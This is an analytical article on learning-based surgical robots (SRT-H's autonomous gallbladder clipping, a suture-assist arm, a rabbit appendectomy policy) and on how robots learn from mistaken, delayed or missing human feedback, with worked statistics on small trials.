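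Retraining only the high-level policy limits what a person can teach. The robot can learn when to open its gripper wider, but not a movement that the low-level policy performs badly or not at all. Shi and colleagues found that their robot was still far from perfect even with a person correcting it throughout, and they concluded that further progress has to come from better low-level skills. The limit has an advantage for surgery, because engineers would have less to check in an update if a hospital's corrections could change only which tested movement the robot chooses, not the movements themselves. They would still have to check the choice, since a well-executed cut at the wrong moment is a serious error.

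The Johns Hopkins group used the same approach with SRT-H and calls it "HL DAgger", for high-level DAgger. Krieger gave an example in Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025). During training, the robot would sometimes make the unstaged mistake of announcing that it was about to cut the left artery, and the researchers would reply, "No, no, no, don't cut the left artery, place the clip."

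### Eight gallbladders out of eight

Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It completed all 17 tasks on every one without human intervention, though ZME Science reports that it corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. Some of these corrections may have been false alarms, since the flag is sometimes wrong.

The phrase "without human intervention" leaves out some human work. The robot paused for a person to load each clip and swap the clip applier for scissors. In the recordings used for training, someone had already separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue so that both were in plain view, and a third robot arm held the gallbladder upright. Krieger told the *Guardian* that this was "really a full procedure", but he told Science Friday that gallbladder surgery has three large parts and that the study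 focused on the clipping and cutting. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* points out that, because the tissue had been removed from the body, the robot also didn't have to deal with bleeding or the movement of breathing. The robot still worked when the group added red dye that looked like blood, which it had not met in training, but dye does not well up from a torn vessel and cover the view as blood can.

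*SutureBot* (2025), a paper on robotic suturing, calls the tasks in SRT-H "notably less-dexterous" than suturing. Other groups have since tried learned policies in living rabbits (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*) and for following a suture in open surgery (*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, 2026).

A perfect score on eight gallbladders is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the robot's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

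(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.37.

Eight runs are therefore too few to distinguish a robot that fails in more than one operation in three from one that almost never fails. The same calculation gives the number of faultless runs needed to set tighter limits on the failure rate.

| Consecutive successes | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37% |
| 30 | 12% |
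| 100 | 3.6% |
| 370 | 1% |

Counting the 136 separate tasks instead of the eight operations does not lower the upper limit on the failure rate. No failures in 136 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.7% per task, which compounds over the 17 tasks in an operation to the same 37%. A robot that failed at one task in 100 would fail in about 16% of its operations, but would still have a one in four chance of completing all eight without a failure.

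The calculation holds only if future gallbladders resemble the eight in the test. If the group excluded abnormal anatomy from the test, as it did from the training data, the calculation does not apply to patients who have it.

The robot was compared with only one expert surgeon doing the same work. It moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. Both made the movements without actually clipping or cutting, so that they could work on the same tissue. Krieger said the team ran the robot "quite slow" to give people time to intervene, so the extra time was partly a precaution.

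### Which parts of the design mattered

In an ablation study, Kim and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of the system and compared success, duration and recovery from mistakes. The first version had no corrective instructions, so the high-level policy could only name the next task. The second had no cameras on the instruments, and the third skipped the fine-tuning on language corrections. The fourth had no hierarchy and went directly from images to movements. Kim and colleagues report that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from mistakes.

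Similar experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. Before any retraining, their two-level robot got one object into the bag in 65% of trials and two objects in 20%, compared with 25% and 0% for a single policy trained on the same data. Neither packed all three objects in any trial. The difference was less consistent in the other tasks, and the single policy did slightly better on the first ingredient of the trail mix (60% against 55%). Two levels seem to help most in long tasks where mistakes can accumulate, such as clipping and cutting.

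Of the four reduced versions of SRT-H, the one without language fine-tuning is the most direct test of whether a surgeon's corrections are worth collecting. The version without corrective instructions tests something else, because most of the data it lacks came from research assistants staging mistakes, which doesn't require anyone to supervise a robot.

### Did the robot learn while it was operating?

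Several reports say or imply that the robot learned while it was operating. The Johns Hopkins statement, reprinted as Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help*, says that during the operation the robot "responded to and learned from voice commands from the team". New Atlas describes it as "correcting and learning in real time", and heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* says experienced surgeons gave it voice commands as it operated.

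In the eight test runs, the robot received no spoken feedback, so it had none to learn from. The paper's abstract says it worked "fully autonomously without human intervention", and Courthouse News reports that it needed no instructions in the test. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs in November 2025 that people overrode or corrected the robot during training, that their corrections became part of the learning process, and that it no longer needed any by the time of testing.

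The self-corrections are probably one source of the confusion. When the clip applier missed and the robot brought it back, the robot changed its movement without any change to its policy, so it would have made the same miss and recovery if given the same picture the next day. The technical vocabulary may be another source. The project page calls the training on spoken corrections "online" fine-tuning, and in machine learning that word often means only that the data come from the robot's own attempts, not that the software changes during an attempt.

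Krieger does not say in interviews how soon after a correction the group retrained the robot. In Shi and colleagues' method, retraining follows each round of feedback, and no account of SRT-H describes an update during a procedure. The evidence suggests that the robot could obey a spoken correction at once, that the group updated it between training sessions, and that a locked model performed the eight test procedures.

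### Misheard, ambiguous and mistaken commands

Nobody spoke to the robot in the test, so the test doesn't show what happens when communication fails. Speech recognition is the obvious weak point. Krieger remembered the sentence "don't cut the left artery, place the clip" from training. If the software missed the first word, the robot would receive an order to cut. Shi and colleagues asked people to say "stop" first and then what they wanted, which is safer because neither part depends on a "don't".

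Even a spoken "stop" works only if the robot recognizes it. Surgeons using the voice-controlled camera that Zhou and colleagues tested sometimes had to repeat a command two or three times. That delay is a nuisance with a camera, but a robot holding scissors could close them while the surgeon is still repeating the command.

A command can also be ambiguous even when the robot receives it correctly. "Left" could mean the left of the picture or the patient's left. "A bit" has no fixed length, so the robot will move about as far as the demonstrators did when they recorded that kind of correction. The training data use the labels "left tube" and "right tube", and Hansen and colleagues say that the left one is typically the duct and the right one typically the artery. But surgeons think in terms of anatomy. Krieger's own example of a redirection is "No, clip the duct first." Something has to translate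 "duct" into left or right, and a translation that assumed the usual arrangement would pick the artery in a patient whose duct was on the right.

The surgeon may be wrong. In the design of Shi and colleagues, a person's command overrides the high-level policy, so a mistaken order to cut would go straight to the policy that moves the scissors. A fixed rule outside the learned software could prevent the worst mistakes, for example by blocking any cut until a camera had confirmed clips on both sides of the blade. But the rule might also block a surgeon who had a good reason to cut early, so she would need a way to take over.

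A wrong command can do further damage later, because the retraining treats every spoken command as correct. A surgeon who regularly says "left" half a second after the robot has begun to move left teaches it to overshoot. Since the retraining happens afterwards, someone could first replay the recordings and remove bad corrections, but that again takes the time of a person who knows the operation.

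### The case for easy intervention

According to the project page, no learning robot is free of mistakes, and designers should accept small, non-critical ones and focus on recovering from them. In this view, people should also be able to interrupt and guide the robot easily when something unexpected happens, ideally by speaking, and each interruption should help the system improve. ZME Science reports that a person can override SRT-H by voice or on a touchscreen.

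Speech is less clearly the best way to correct SRT-H than to direct a camera robot. A surgeon directing a camera robot has both hands busy dissecting, but one supervising SRT-H has both hands free and could press a button or take the controls. Speech works well for changing the plan, because "clip the duct first" takes a second to say and would be awkward to express with a joystick. Manual control is probably better for moving an instrument two millimetres, and a pedal has the advantage for an emergency stop that it doesn't depend on speech recognition.

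Krieger considers it most important that the robot announce what it will do next, so that the surgeon can confirm or redirect it. This is valuable for steps that cannot be undone. In the example from training, the announcement let people object before the robot cut anything. But the announcement comes from the high-level policy, and some mistakes happen below that level. Another of the project's videos shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once. If the robot had announced that it was about to clip the left tube, it would have described the plan correctly while the instrument was going to the wrong place, so the surgeon has to watch the instrument as well as listen.

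The surgeon would have less to watch for if the robot could detect when it was likely to fail, and the Johns Hopkins team is considering using estimates of uncertainty to do this. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a robot that requests human help when its predictions become too uncertain. All ten trials with two arms moving soft tissue ended successfully. When the software measured uncertainty by position, it requested help seven times, although only one trial needed it. When it measured uncertainty by rotation, it requested help once, in a trial that did need it. The researchers had set both thresholds on a one-armed task, and only the rotation threshold worked well with two arms, so a surgical robot might need new thresholds for each step of an operation.

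## Two learned assistants tested in 2026

SRT-H worked by itself on organs removed from pigs. In two 2026 studies, learned policies shared the work with a surgeon. A group at Harvard Medical School had a robot arm assist a surgeon during suturing, and a group at Seoul National University Hospital let a robot operate in living rabbits.

### Following the thread

When a surgeon closes a wound with a running stitch, she holds the needle in one hand and steadies the tissue with forceps in the other. After each stitch, an assistant pulls the trailing thread tight and keeps it out of the way so that the last stitch doesn't loosen and the thread doesn't tangle. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, the Harvard group used a cheap open-source arm for this job, with a gripper and two webcams, one on the arm and one at the side.

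One person steered the arm by moving a second arm of the same type, and recorded 160 demonstrations on a silicone skin pad, totaling less than an hour. The group used these demonstrations to train four policies. It trained ACT and Diffusion Policy from scratch. SmolVLA and π₀ were existing models that link pictures and language to robot movements, and the group retrained only the part that produces the movements.

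In the controlled test, a person held the thread still and the robot had to find and grasp it without help. Each policy had 20 attempts with a blue surgical drape around the pad, as in training, and 20 without the drape, which left the cluttered room in view.

| Policy | Success with drape | Success without drape | Average time per attempt, with drape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 13.8 s |
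| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | 27.8 s |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10.9 s |
| π₀ | 75% | 50% | 6.6 s |

With the drape in place, the best and worst policies were five successes apart. Two equally good policies would differ by that much by chance about one time in five. Removing the drape had a clearer effect. Without it, Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt at the task in 18 of 20 trials, although the thread, pad and cameras were unchanged.

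Most failures with the drape were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. The side camera helped prevent these. π₀ succeeded 45% of the time when trained with only the arm camera and 15% when trained with only the side camera. If a surgeon's shoulder blocked a camera during an operation, the robot might do even worse than these single-camera versions, because its policy would have been trained with both views.

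An attempt counted as a success once the robot grasped the thread. The test did not measure whether the robot then pulled with the right force, and the group says measuring this would require real tissue.

### Twenty-three stitches out of 25

The group then had π₀ assist a surgeon sewing on a phantom. In three of five rounds, the surgeon completed all five stitches with its help. The other two failed on the fifth stitch, when the gripper came in so far off target that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument and correct the arm by hand.

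The robot succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 99%. Even at 92%, interruptions would be common when closing a long wound. If each stitch were independent, the robot would complete 20 in a row only about 19% of the time.

Both failures may have occurred on the fifth stitch by chance, though that would happen only one time in 25 if every stitch were equally risky. By the fifth stitch the thread is shorter and the surgeon has moved along the wound, so the robot may have faced positions that were rare in its demonstrations. The group instead points to depth perception and the narrow gripper.

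The surgeon could also nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper without the stitch counting as a failure. This is realistic, since surgeons do the same for human assistants. But the 92% therefore measures how well the surgeon and robot worked together, so it isn't comparable with the 75% that π₀ achieved without help.

Nudging the thread does not stop the arm. The study describes no pedal, voice command or other stop control, and in the two failed rounds the surgeon had to release the needle holder or the forceps. In a patient, she might have to do this with the needle halfway through a blood vessel. A pedal or a spoken "stop" would leave both her hands in place, but if the arm froze with the thread in its gripper, she could pull against it and tear the tissue. The stop control might therefore also have to open the gripper.

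### Learning from hand-held instruments

The suture robot learned from demonstrations that a person gave through a robot arm. Most keyhole surgery doesn't use a robot, and the only record of how the surgeon moved her instruments is the video. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes a small logger that fits on the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the patient, and records the instrument's movements.

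A motion sensor in the logger measures how the instrument is tilted and rotated. A second sensor uses light to measure the distance *r* from the logger to the port where the instrument enters the body. If the distance from the logger to the tip is *ℓ*, the tip is at a depth of

*d* = *ℓ* − *r*.

A magnetic sensor on the handle records how far the jaws are open, and another channel records when the surgeon presses the pedal for electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current.

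These readings arrive with different delays. In the first version of the logger, the angles were about 25 milliseconds late and the depth was 349 milliseconds late, mainly because the software smoothed the depth readings. Without a correction, the training data would pair each picture with a depth from a third of a second earlier. The Seoul group moved an instrument with a robot arm whose position they knew precisely, measured each sensor's delay and shifted its readings to correct for it. This reduced the depth error during movement from 2.7 to 1.4 millimetres.

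In simulation, a policy trained on the corrected data lifted the appendix safely in 13 of 16 attempts, compared with 3 of 16 for the same design trained on uncorrected data.

### Choosing and retraining the policy

The group compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 attempts each. An attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue without straining the entry port. The best design succeeded in 13 attempts and strained the port in the other three. With so many designs and so few attempts, some of its lead was probably due to luck.

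The comparison also revealed a problem with judging policies by how closely they match recorded demonstrations. As the group let training alter more of the network that processes the images, the policy's error on recordings it had not trained on fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts that strained the port rose from 6% to 69%. The version with the smallest error was the most dangerous. A hospital that retrained its robot overnight would therefore have to test the new version on a simulator or phantom, because checking it against recordings could be misleading.

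The group first trained the winning design on 533 demonstrations from rabbit cadavers. It strained no ports in about 18 minutes of work on another cadaver with two real robot arms. The group then retrained it from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits. In each animal, a surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly without current, then made it once with the current on. The live training data included hundreds of approaches to the appendix but the anatomy of only four animals. SRT-H has the same limitation.

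The Seoul group concludes that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. It bases this on the finding that starting from the cadaver-trained policy made almost no difference once all the live recordings were available, which suggests that the cadaver recordings were no longer needed. But the group never tried the cadaver-trained policy in a live animal, so it has not shown that cadaver recordings alone would be insufficient.

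### One attempt in each of four rabbits

The group tested the retrained policy on four more live rabbits in one day. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to select the phase of the task the robot would perform. She could take over at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
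| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | – |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | – |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |

In the first three rabbits, the robot grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix without the surgeon taking over. In the fourth, the left arm's joints were in an awkward position at the hand-over, and a separate safety limit stopped the arm before the policy could move it. The surgeon finished by hand. The group attributes this failure to the controller, not the policy, but a patient's safety would depend on both.

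All four animals survived the following week without visible abnormalities. Three successes in three attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 71%, by the same calculation as for SRT-H's eight gallbladders.

In rabbits 2 and 3, the robot started with two of six measurements outside the range of the demonstrations. The surgeon checked these measurements before handing over control, so the check evidently did not prevent this. The robot coped both times, but its training gave no assurance that it would.

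The software blocks the current unless the cutting jaws are closed. The group also reports that the jaws were closed in every recorded sample while the current was on, but this shows only that the block worked, not that the policy had learned to be careful. The block also can't detect whether the jaws are holding the appendix or the bowel beside it.

### What failed under a different endoscope

The surgeon had to choose the phase because the phase predictor, the software meant to do so, had failed. The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, which is too little to determine whether the robot is about to lift the appendix or has already lifted it. The phase predictor, a second network, therefore estimates from the video which of four phases is under way: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. It also estimates how much of the phase has passed and how soon the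 next will begin.

During the cadaver test with the real arms, the predictor typically jumped to the last phase within about ten seconds and could not go back, because the group had designed it to move only forwards. In the live rabbits, they therefore had the surgeon choose the phase from the start, while the predictor ran in the background. Its prediction matched her choice on 24.6% of the policy's steps, about as often as a random guess among four phases would. In simulation, relying on a predictor trained on demonstration video had cut the policy's success rate from 81% to 25%.

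*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* attributes the failure in the rabbits to the endoscope used in deployment, which produced different images from those in training. That is plausible, but the group did not test the endoscope's effect separately. The animals were also different, and robot arms now held the instruments. The forward-only rule could also have turned a brief error into a lasting one.

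The policy received pictures from the same endoscope and still completed the task three times. It may have handled the new images better, or relied more on the measured positions of the instruments, which don't depend on the endoscope. A hospital that changed its endoscope might not notice that one of the robot's networks had stopped working, because the robot could still finish the operation.

Phase recognition often gets worse in a new hospital, though seldom this badly. Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, trained a model on 104 public recordings of gallbladder surgery and tested it on recordings from their own hospital. It did significantly worse than a model trained on local recordings, which was right about 80% of the time. Training on both sources worked best. In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*,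 accuracy ranged from 79% to 89%, depending on which set of recordings the researchers had left out of training.

Even small changes to the equipment can make a learned robot less reliable. In *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026), moving the camera three centimetres reduced a surgical robot's success rate from 95% to 65%, although the researchers had varied the camera's position during training. The same move reduced the success rate of an ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) policy from 95% to 35%.

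Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied software that marks where it is safe or dangerous to cut. When they simulated extra light on an area the software considered safe, about 5% of the pixels it had marked as dangerous changed to safe. Surgeons usually point the light where they are cutting, so the software had learned to treat bright areas as safe. Its training images came from 136 institutions, and testing it on more images of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake. Adding random patches of light to the training images reduced the share of pixels that changed to 1.5%.

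A learned policy can keep most of its success rate when the endoscope changes. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to steer a flexible endoscope through a hole in a silicone phantom. It succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts. The same policy succeeded in 13 to 15 of 21 attempts in each of three changed settings: a thinner endoscope, dimmer light, and a smaller hole beside an obstacle. However, the thinner endoscope came from the same product range and had more room to pass through the original hole.

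### The surgeon as a fallback

In the rabbit trial, the surgeon successfully took over from the phase predictor. But she knew before the operation that she would have to choose the phase, and the robot worked for at most 34 seconds while she supervised from a console. The trial did not test whether a surgeon who expected the predictor to work would notice its failure in time. Taking over would have been harder for the suture robot's surgeon, who had no hand free to press a key.

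Her keypress also replaced only part of the predictor's output. The predictor still supplied the two timing estimates, so she might tell the robot to start lifting while the predictor signaled that the lift was nearly over. This mismatch did no visible harm in three operations, but she had no way to correct it.

People do not always agree on the phase either. In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, surgeons who labelled recordings agreed with one another about 90% of the time on average. A surgeon choosing phases during an operation has less time to think than someone labelling a recording, and pressing "cut" too early could be far more serious than a wrong label. But requiring a keypress before the cut gives her a chance to check that the jaws are holding the right tissue.

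### What the robots learned, and what patients could expect

Both robots did all their learning before their trials. The suture policy learned from the 160 demonstrations on silicone, and the final appendectomy policy learned from the 849 in live rabbits. Neither study describes an update during or after its trial, so only the surgeons adapted, by nudging the thread during suturing and choosing the phase during the appendectomy.

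The trials produced useful material for an update. The surgeon's keypresses labelled pictures from the new endoscope with the correct phase, the kind of local data that Renz-Kiefel and colleagues found helpful. The Harvard group could also record a person recovering from the two bad approaches on the fifth stitch.

Neither study can show how patients would fare. The suture robot worked on silicone, which does not bleed or tear as tissue does. Its arm was not sterile, and the group did not compare it with a human assistant. The appendectomy study used live animals, but people usually have their appendix removed because it is inflamed, and the study mentions no disease in the rabbits. The rabbit whose operation the surgeon finished by hand also survived, so a week's survival is weak evidence of the quality of the robot's work. If the robot caused a serious complication in one operation out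 of 20, there would still be an 86% chance that none of its three rabbits had one.

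## Experiments with late, mistaken and missing human feedback

The suture and appendectomy robots learned from demonstrations that people recorded on purpose. A robot that learned from a surgeon's reactions during operations would have poorer data, because she may press the wrong button, object a second too late, or let a mistake pass while she is busy with a bleeding vessel.

The most direct experiments on late, mistaken and missing feedback come from outside surgery. They used general-purpose robot arms, driving simulators and computer games, often with a program in place of the person. The way these faults affect learning also applies to surgery, because a late correction gets applied to the wrong movement whether the robot is holding a towel or an artery. Success rates from these experiments do not carry over, because a simulated car that crashes goes back to the start of the road, and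 the person supervising it has nothing else to do.

### Wrong labels

Many of these systems learn from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. The software then fits a reward model, a function that gives each clip a score *R*, so that

probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as the reward.

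The harm from wrong labels depends on how the errors arise. If people press the wrong key with the same probability *ε* whatever they are watching, the better clip still collects more votes as long as *ε* is below one half. But the gap in votes shrinks to 1 − 2*ε* of its original size, so the software needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as many labels to detect it. That is about three times as many with 20% of the labels flipped and 25 times as many with 40% flipped, while labels with half flipped contain no information.

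People are also more likely to pick the wrong clip when two are almost equally good. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates this by adding noise to the underlying scores, which mainly flips labels between clips with similar scores. These errors usually do little harm, because the robot ends up with a movement almost as good as the better one. But they can be serious in surgery, where two cuts a millimetre apart can look alike on video and one of them may open the bile duct.

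Consistent errors are the most harmful. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the chance of a wrong label as a function of the two clips being compared. If that chance is the same for every pair, the errors are random. But if it exceeds one half for some kind of clip, such as close-up views that a rater dislikes, more labels make the software more certain of the wrong answer. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns people who rate language models' answers, raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias. Surgeons who trained in the same department might share one too.

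Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested different errors on a simulated arm that had to press a button. A program supplied the labels. In one version, the arm learned from comparisons alone. In another, it started with an engineer's rough score, based on the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, and used the comparisons only to correct that score.

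| Errors in the labels | Success with comparisons alone | Success with a rough starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on close calls | 72% | 98.5% |
| 10% flipped at random | 16% | 99% |
| 15% flipped at random | 2% | 46% |

The experiment in the first row used a different learning method and less training, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The other two rows show that a small increase in random errors can ruin the result.

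Labels can override the rough starting score that a robot is given. When Cao and colleagues deliberately reversed that score, the arm still reached 100% success, because it learned from the labels to do the opposite of what the score rewarded. Enough bad labels could presumably override a good score in the same way, so a surgical robot's safety rules, such as keeping a blade away from an artery, have to be separate from the reward it learns.

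### How many labels it takes

At its balanced threshold, the EEG decoder in Stuttgart is right about 62% of the time. If labels are that accurate and independent of each other, a majority vote is right 72% of the time with five labels and 80% with 11. Reaching 95% takes about 43 labels.

Forty-three labels from one surgeon may be worth far less. If she makes the same mistake 43 times, the vote will be no more reliable than her first answer. Milder dependence matters too. When the errors in any two labels have a correlation *ρ*, *n* labels are worth only

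*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.1, 43 labels are worth about eight, and no number of labels is ever worth more than ten.

### Filtering out the errors

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, tried to remove wrong labels before the robot learned from them. They trained three reward models side by side. The software selected the 60% of each batch of comparisons that best fitted the first model's scores and used them to train the second. The second model's selection trained the third, and the third's trained the first. Wrong labels tend to contradict the rest of the data, so they fit badly. Training each model on another's selection makes it less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

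A simulated arm had to press a button, open a drawer and use a hammer while a program flipped 20% to 40% of the labels at random. Even with 40% flipped, the arm succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task, and about 90% on the button. The filter was only partly responsible. The arm also imitated one to three expert demonstrations per task, both before and during its trial and error, so some of its training data was always correct. Without demonstrations, the arm failed completely on the button task when it had no filter, and succeeded about 40% of the time with one. Adding a single demonstration raised success to about 90%.

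This filter works well when labels are flipped at random. On the hammer task, it raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. But if a surgeon's labels were consistently wrong, all three models would learn her error. Her wrong labels would fit the models well, and the filter might discard the correct ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested more realistic errors by using labels from a commercial vision-language model. On the drawer task, 36% of the labels were wrong, but the arm still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong and the arm performed poorly.

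### Ratings that change with time

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied errors in feedback from real people. It used recordings of 50 people who watched software agents learn three simulated games (bowling, finding treasure, and hide-and-seek) and rated the agents continuously for five or ten minutes per game. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times.

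Ji and Chen suggest that people's standards changed, perhaps because they rewarded an agent for exploring at first and later expected it to head for the goal. Ji and Chen's plots and examples would look much the same if people had simply been careless, but their remedy, which assumes changing standards, improved the results.

The remedy was to compare ratings only within five-second windows, during which a person's standards should hardly change. Ten ratings in a window give 45 comparisons, and the software treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. It trains a separate reward model for each person, and the agent keeps learning from it after the person has left. For the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, this worked better than learning from the raw ratings in all three games, but for all 50 people it did slightly worse in the treasure game.

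Ji and Chen then took a vote of the 50 reward models on each comparison. Voting gave the best results in every game, and in the two harder games it beat a reward that experts designed by hand. A hospital could send the recording of an operation to 50 raters afterwards, since they could not all be in the operating room.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose training a policy for each group of similar users, as a compromise between one shared policy and a separate one for each surgeon. They simulated 30 users who each gave 50 or 100 labels. A few group policies generally suited these users better than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user. This largely held even when errors altered 28% of the labels. However, the users were programs whose preferences differed only in how they weighted the same three qualities.

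### Late corrections

If a surgeon objects half a second after an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second goes wrong, the instrument has already travelled another 5 millimetres. Software that links the objection to the current movement will therefore mark the wrong part of the path as the mistake. Shifting every objection back by half a second would solve this if the delay were always that long. If the delay varies between 0.2 seconds and one second, the mistake could be anywhere along an 8-millimetre stretch.

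Late takeovers also give the robot the wrong examples to learn from. If the expert in HG-DAgger takes the controls just before the blade reaches an artery, the robot learns how to back away from an artery but not how to avoid drifting towards one.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an older method that labels the moments shortly before a takeover as bad and the moments without one as good. This works only if people react promptly. But *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out that a delay can be informative, because it partly reflects how much error a person will tolerate.

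Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, asked people supervising a simulated car how late they had taken over. People graded the situation at each takeover from 1 to 4: 1 meant a minor slip, 2 a mistake that would soon cause a crash, 3 an emergency, and 4 a crash they had failed to prevent. They could give these grades after all the driving was over.

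The software uses the grades to learn a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. It compares a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover with one that did not. If the person was at least as tolerant of errors in the first stretch as in the second, the first should have the higher total cost. One comparison cannot identify which action was harmful. But over many comparisons, harmless actions appear in both kinds of stretch, while harmful ones appear mainly before takeovers, so the harmful ones end up with higher costs. The policy then learns to copy the person's driving and to avoid costly actions everywhere else.

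The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Simulated road | HG-DAgger | With graded delays |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

The older method, which assumes prompt reactions, failed in every highway run. The quality of the grades mattered too. Zhu and colleagues had told people roughly how tolerant to be, and to become more tolerant as the car improved. When the software used those target grades instead of the ones people gave, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. The instructions also made some of the delay deliberate, and a distracted surgeon's delays may be less regular.

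In a separate test in which a program supervised a simulated humanoid, Zhu and colleagues found that late corrections were less useful even when the amount of training data was the same. HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. The humanoid's runs ended early about three times as often after training with long delays as after training with short ones.

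### Correcting a movement before it happens

People can react sooner if they can see what the robot is about to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) displayed a simulated car's predicted path for the next second, so that a person could take over before a crash. The software also assumed that the person would have made the same correction at the next four predicted positions, which cover 0.4 seconds. Extending this assumption much further made the results worse, because a steering correction that is right at one moment may be wrong a second later.

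The car's policy changed while the person was supervising it. After 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. The person had to drive 29% of the time, compared with 49%. But a car's path over the next second is fairly easy to predict from its speed and steering. Software could predict a surgical instrument's path in much the same way, but predicting how tissue will stretch or tear when the instrument reaches it would be harder.

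Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tried a similar idea on a real robot arm. The operator wore a headset that showed the arm's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds where it would happen in the room, and held a trigger to take over if the plan looked wrong. The policy kept generating planned movements during the takeover, so the software could pair each rejected plan with what the operator did instead. The group collected five runs with corrections for each condition and retrained the policy only afterwards.

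The tasks included folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. Average success was 70% when operators had a preview, compared with 44% for HG-DAgger, which had none. With a larger policy that had already learned from other robot data, the averages were 77% and 58%. Robots trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, since their training data contained fewer rescues.

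Jiang and colleagues also tested the timing of the corrections and the training method separately. The table shows their results averaged over the four tasks, with 25 attempts per task.

| Corrections used for training | Robot copies the corrections | Robot learns to prefer corrections to rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two runs with a preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

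The preview helped much more when the robot also learned from the rejected proposals. However, that method's performance collapsed when the data contained both kinds of correction, while simple copying did best with the mixture. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the value of mixing depends on the training method. This is a serious concern for surgery, because even a surgeon with a preview would catch some mistakes early and others late.

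A preview would be fairly easy to add to a da Vinci console, where the surgeon already looks at a three-dimensional picture. However, the drawn path might hide tissue that she needs to see. Early correction could also teach the robot to avoid safe movements if the surgeon is cautious, because nobody learns whether a movement would have gone wrong if she stops it before it happens.

### When no correction comes

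If software scores silence as +1 and a correction as −1, an action that the surgeon corrects a fraction *q* of the time has an average score of

(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*.

A robot might sometimes pull too hard on tissue, mostly while the surgeon is busy with a bleed. She corrects this only 10% of the time, so pulling too hard gets an average score of 0.8. A gentler pull is safe, but she adjusts it 15% of the time because she prefers a different angle, so it averages 0.7. The robot therefore learns to pull too hard. Data from more operations would not help, because both averages are already accurate.

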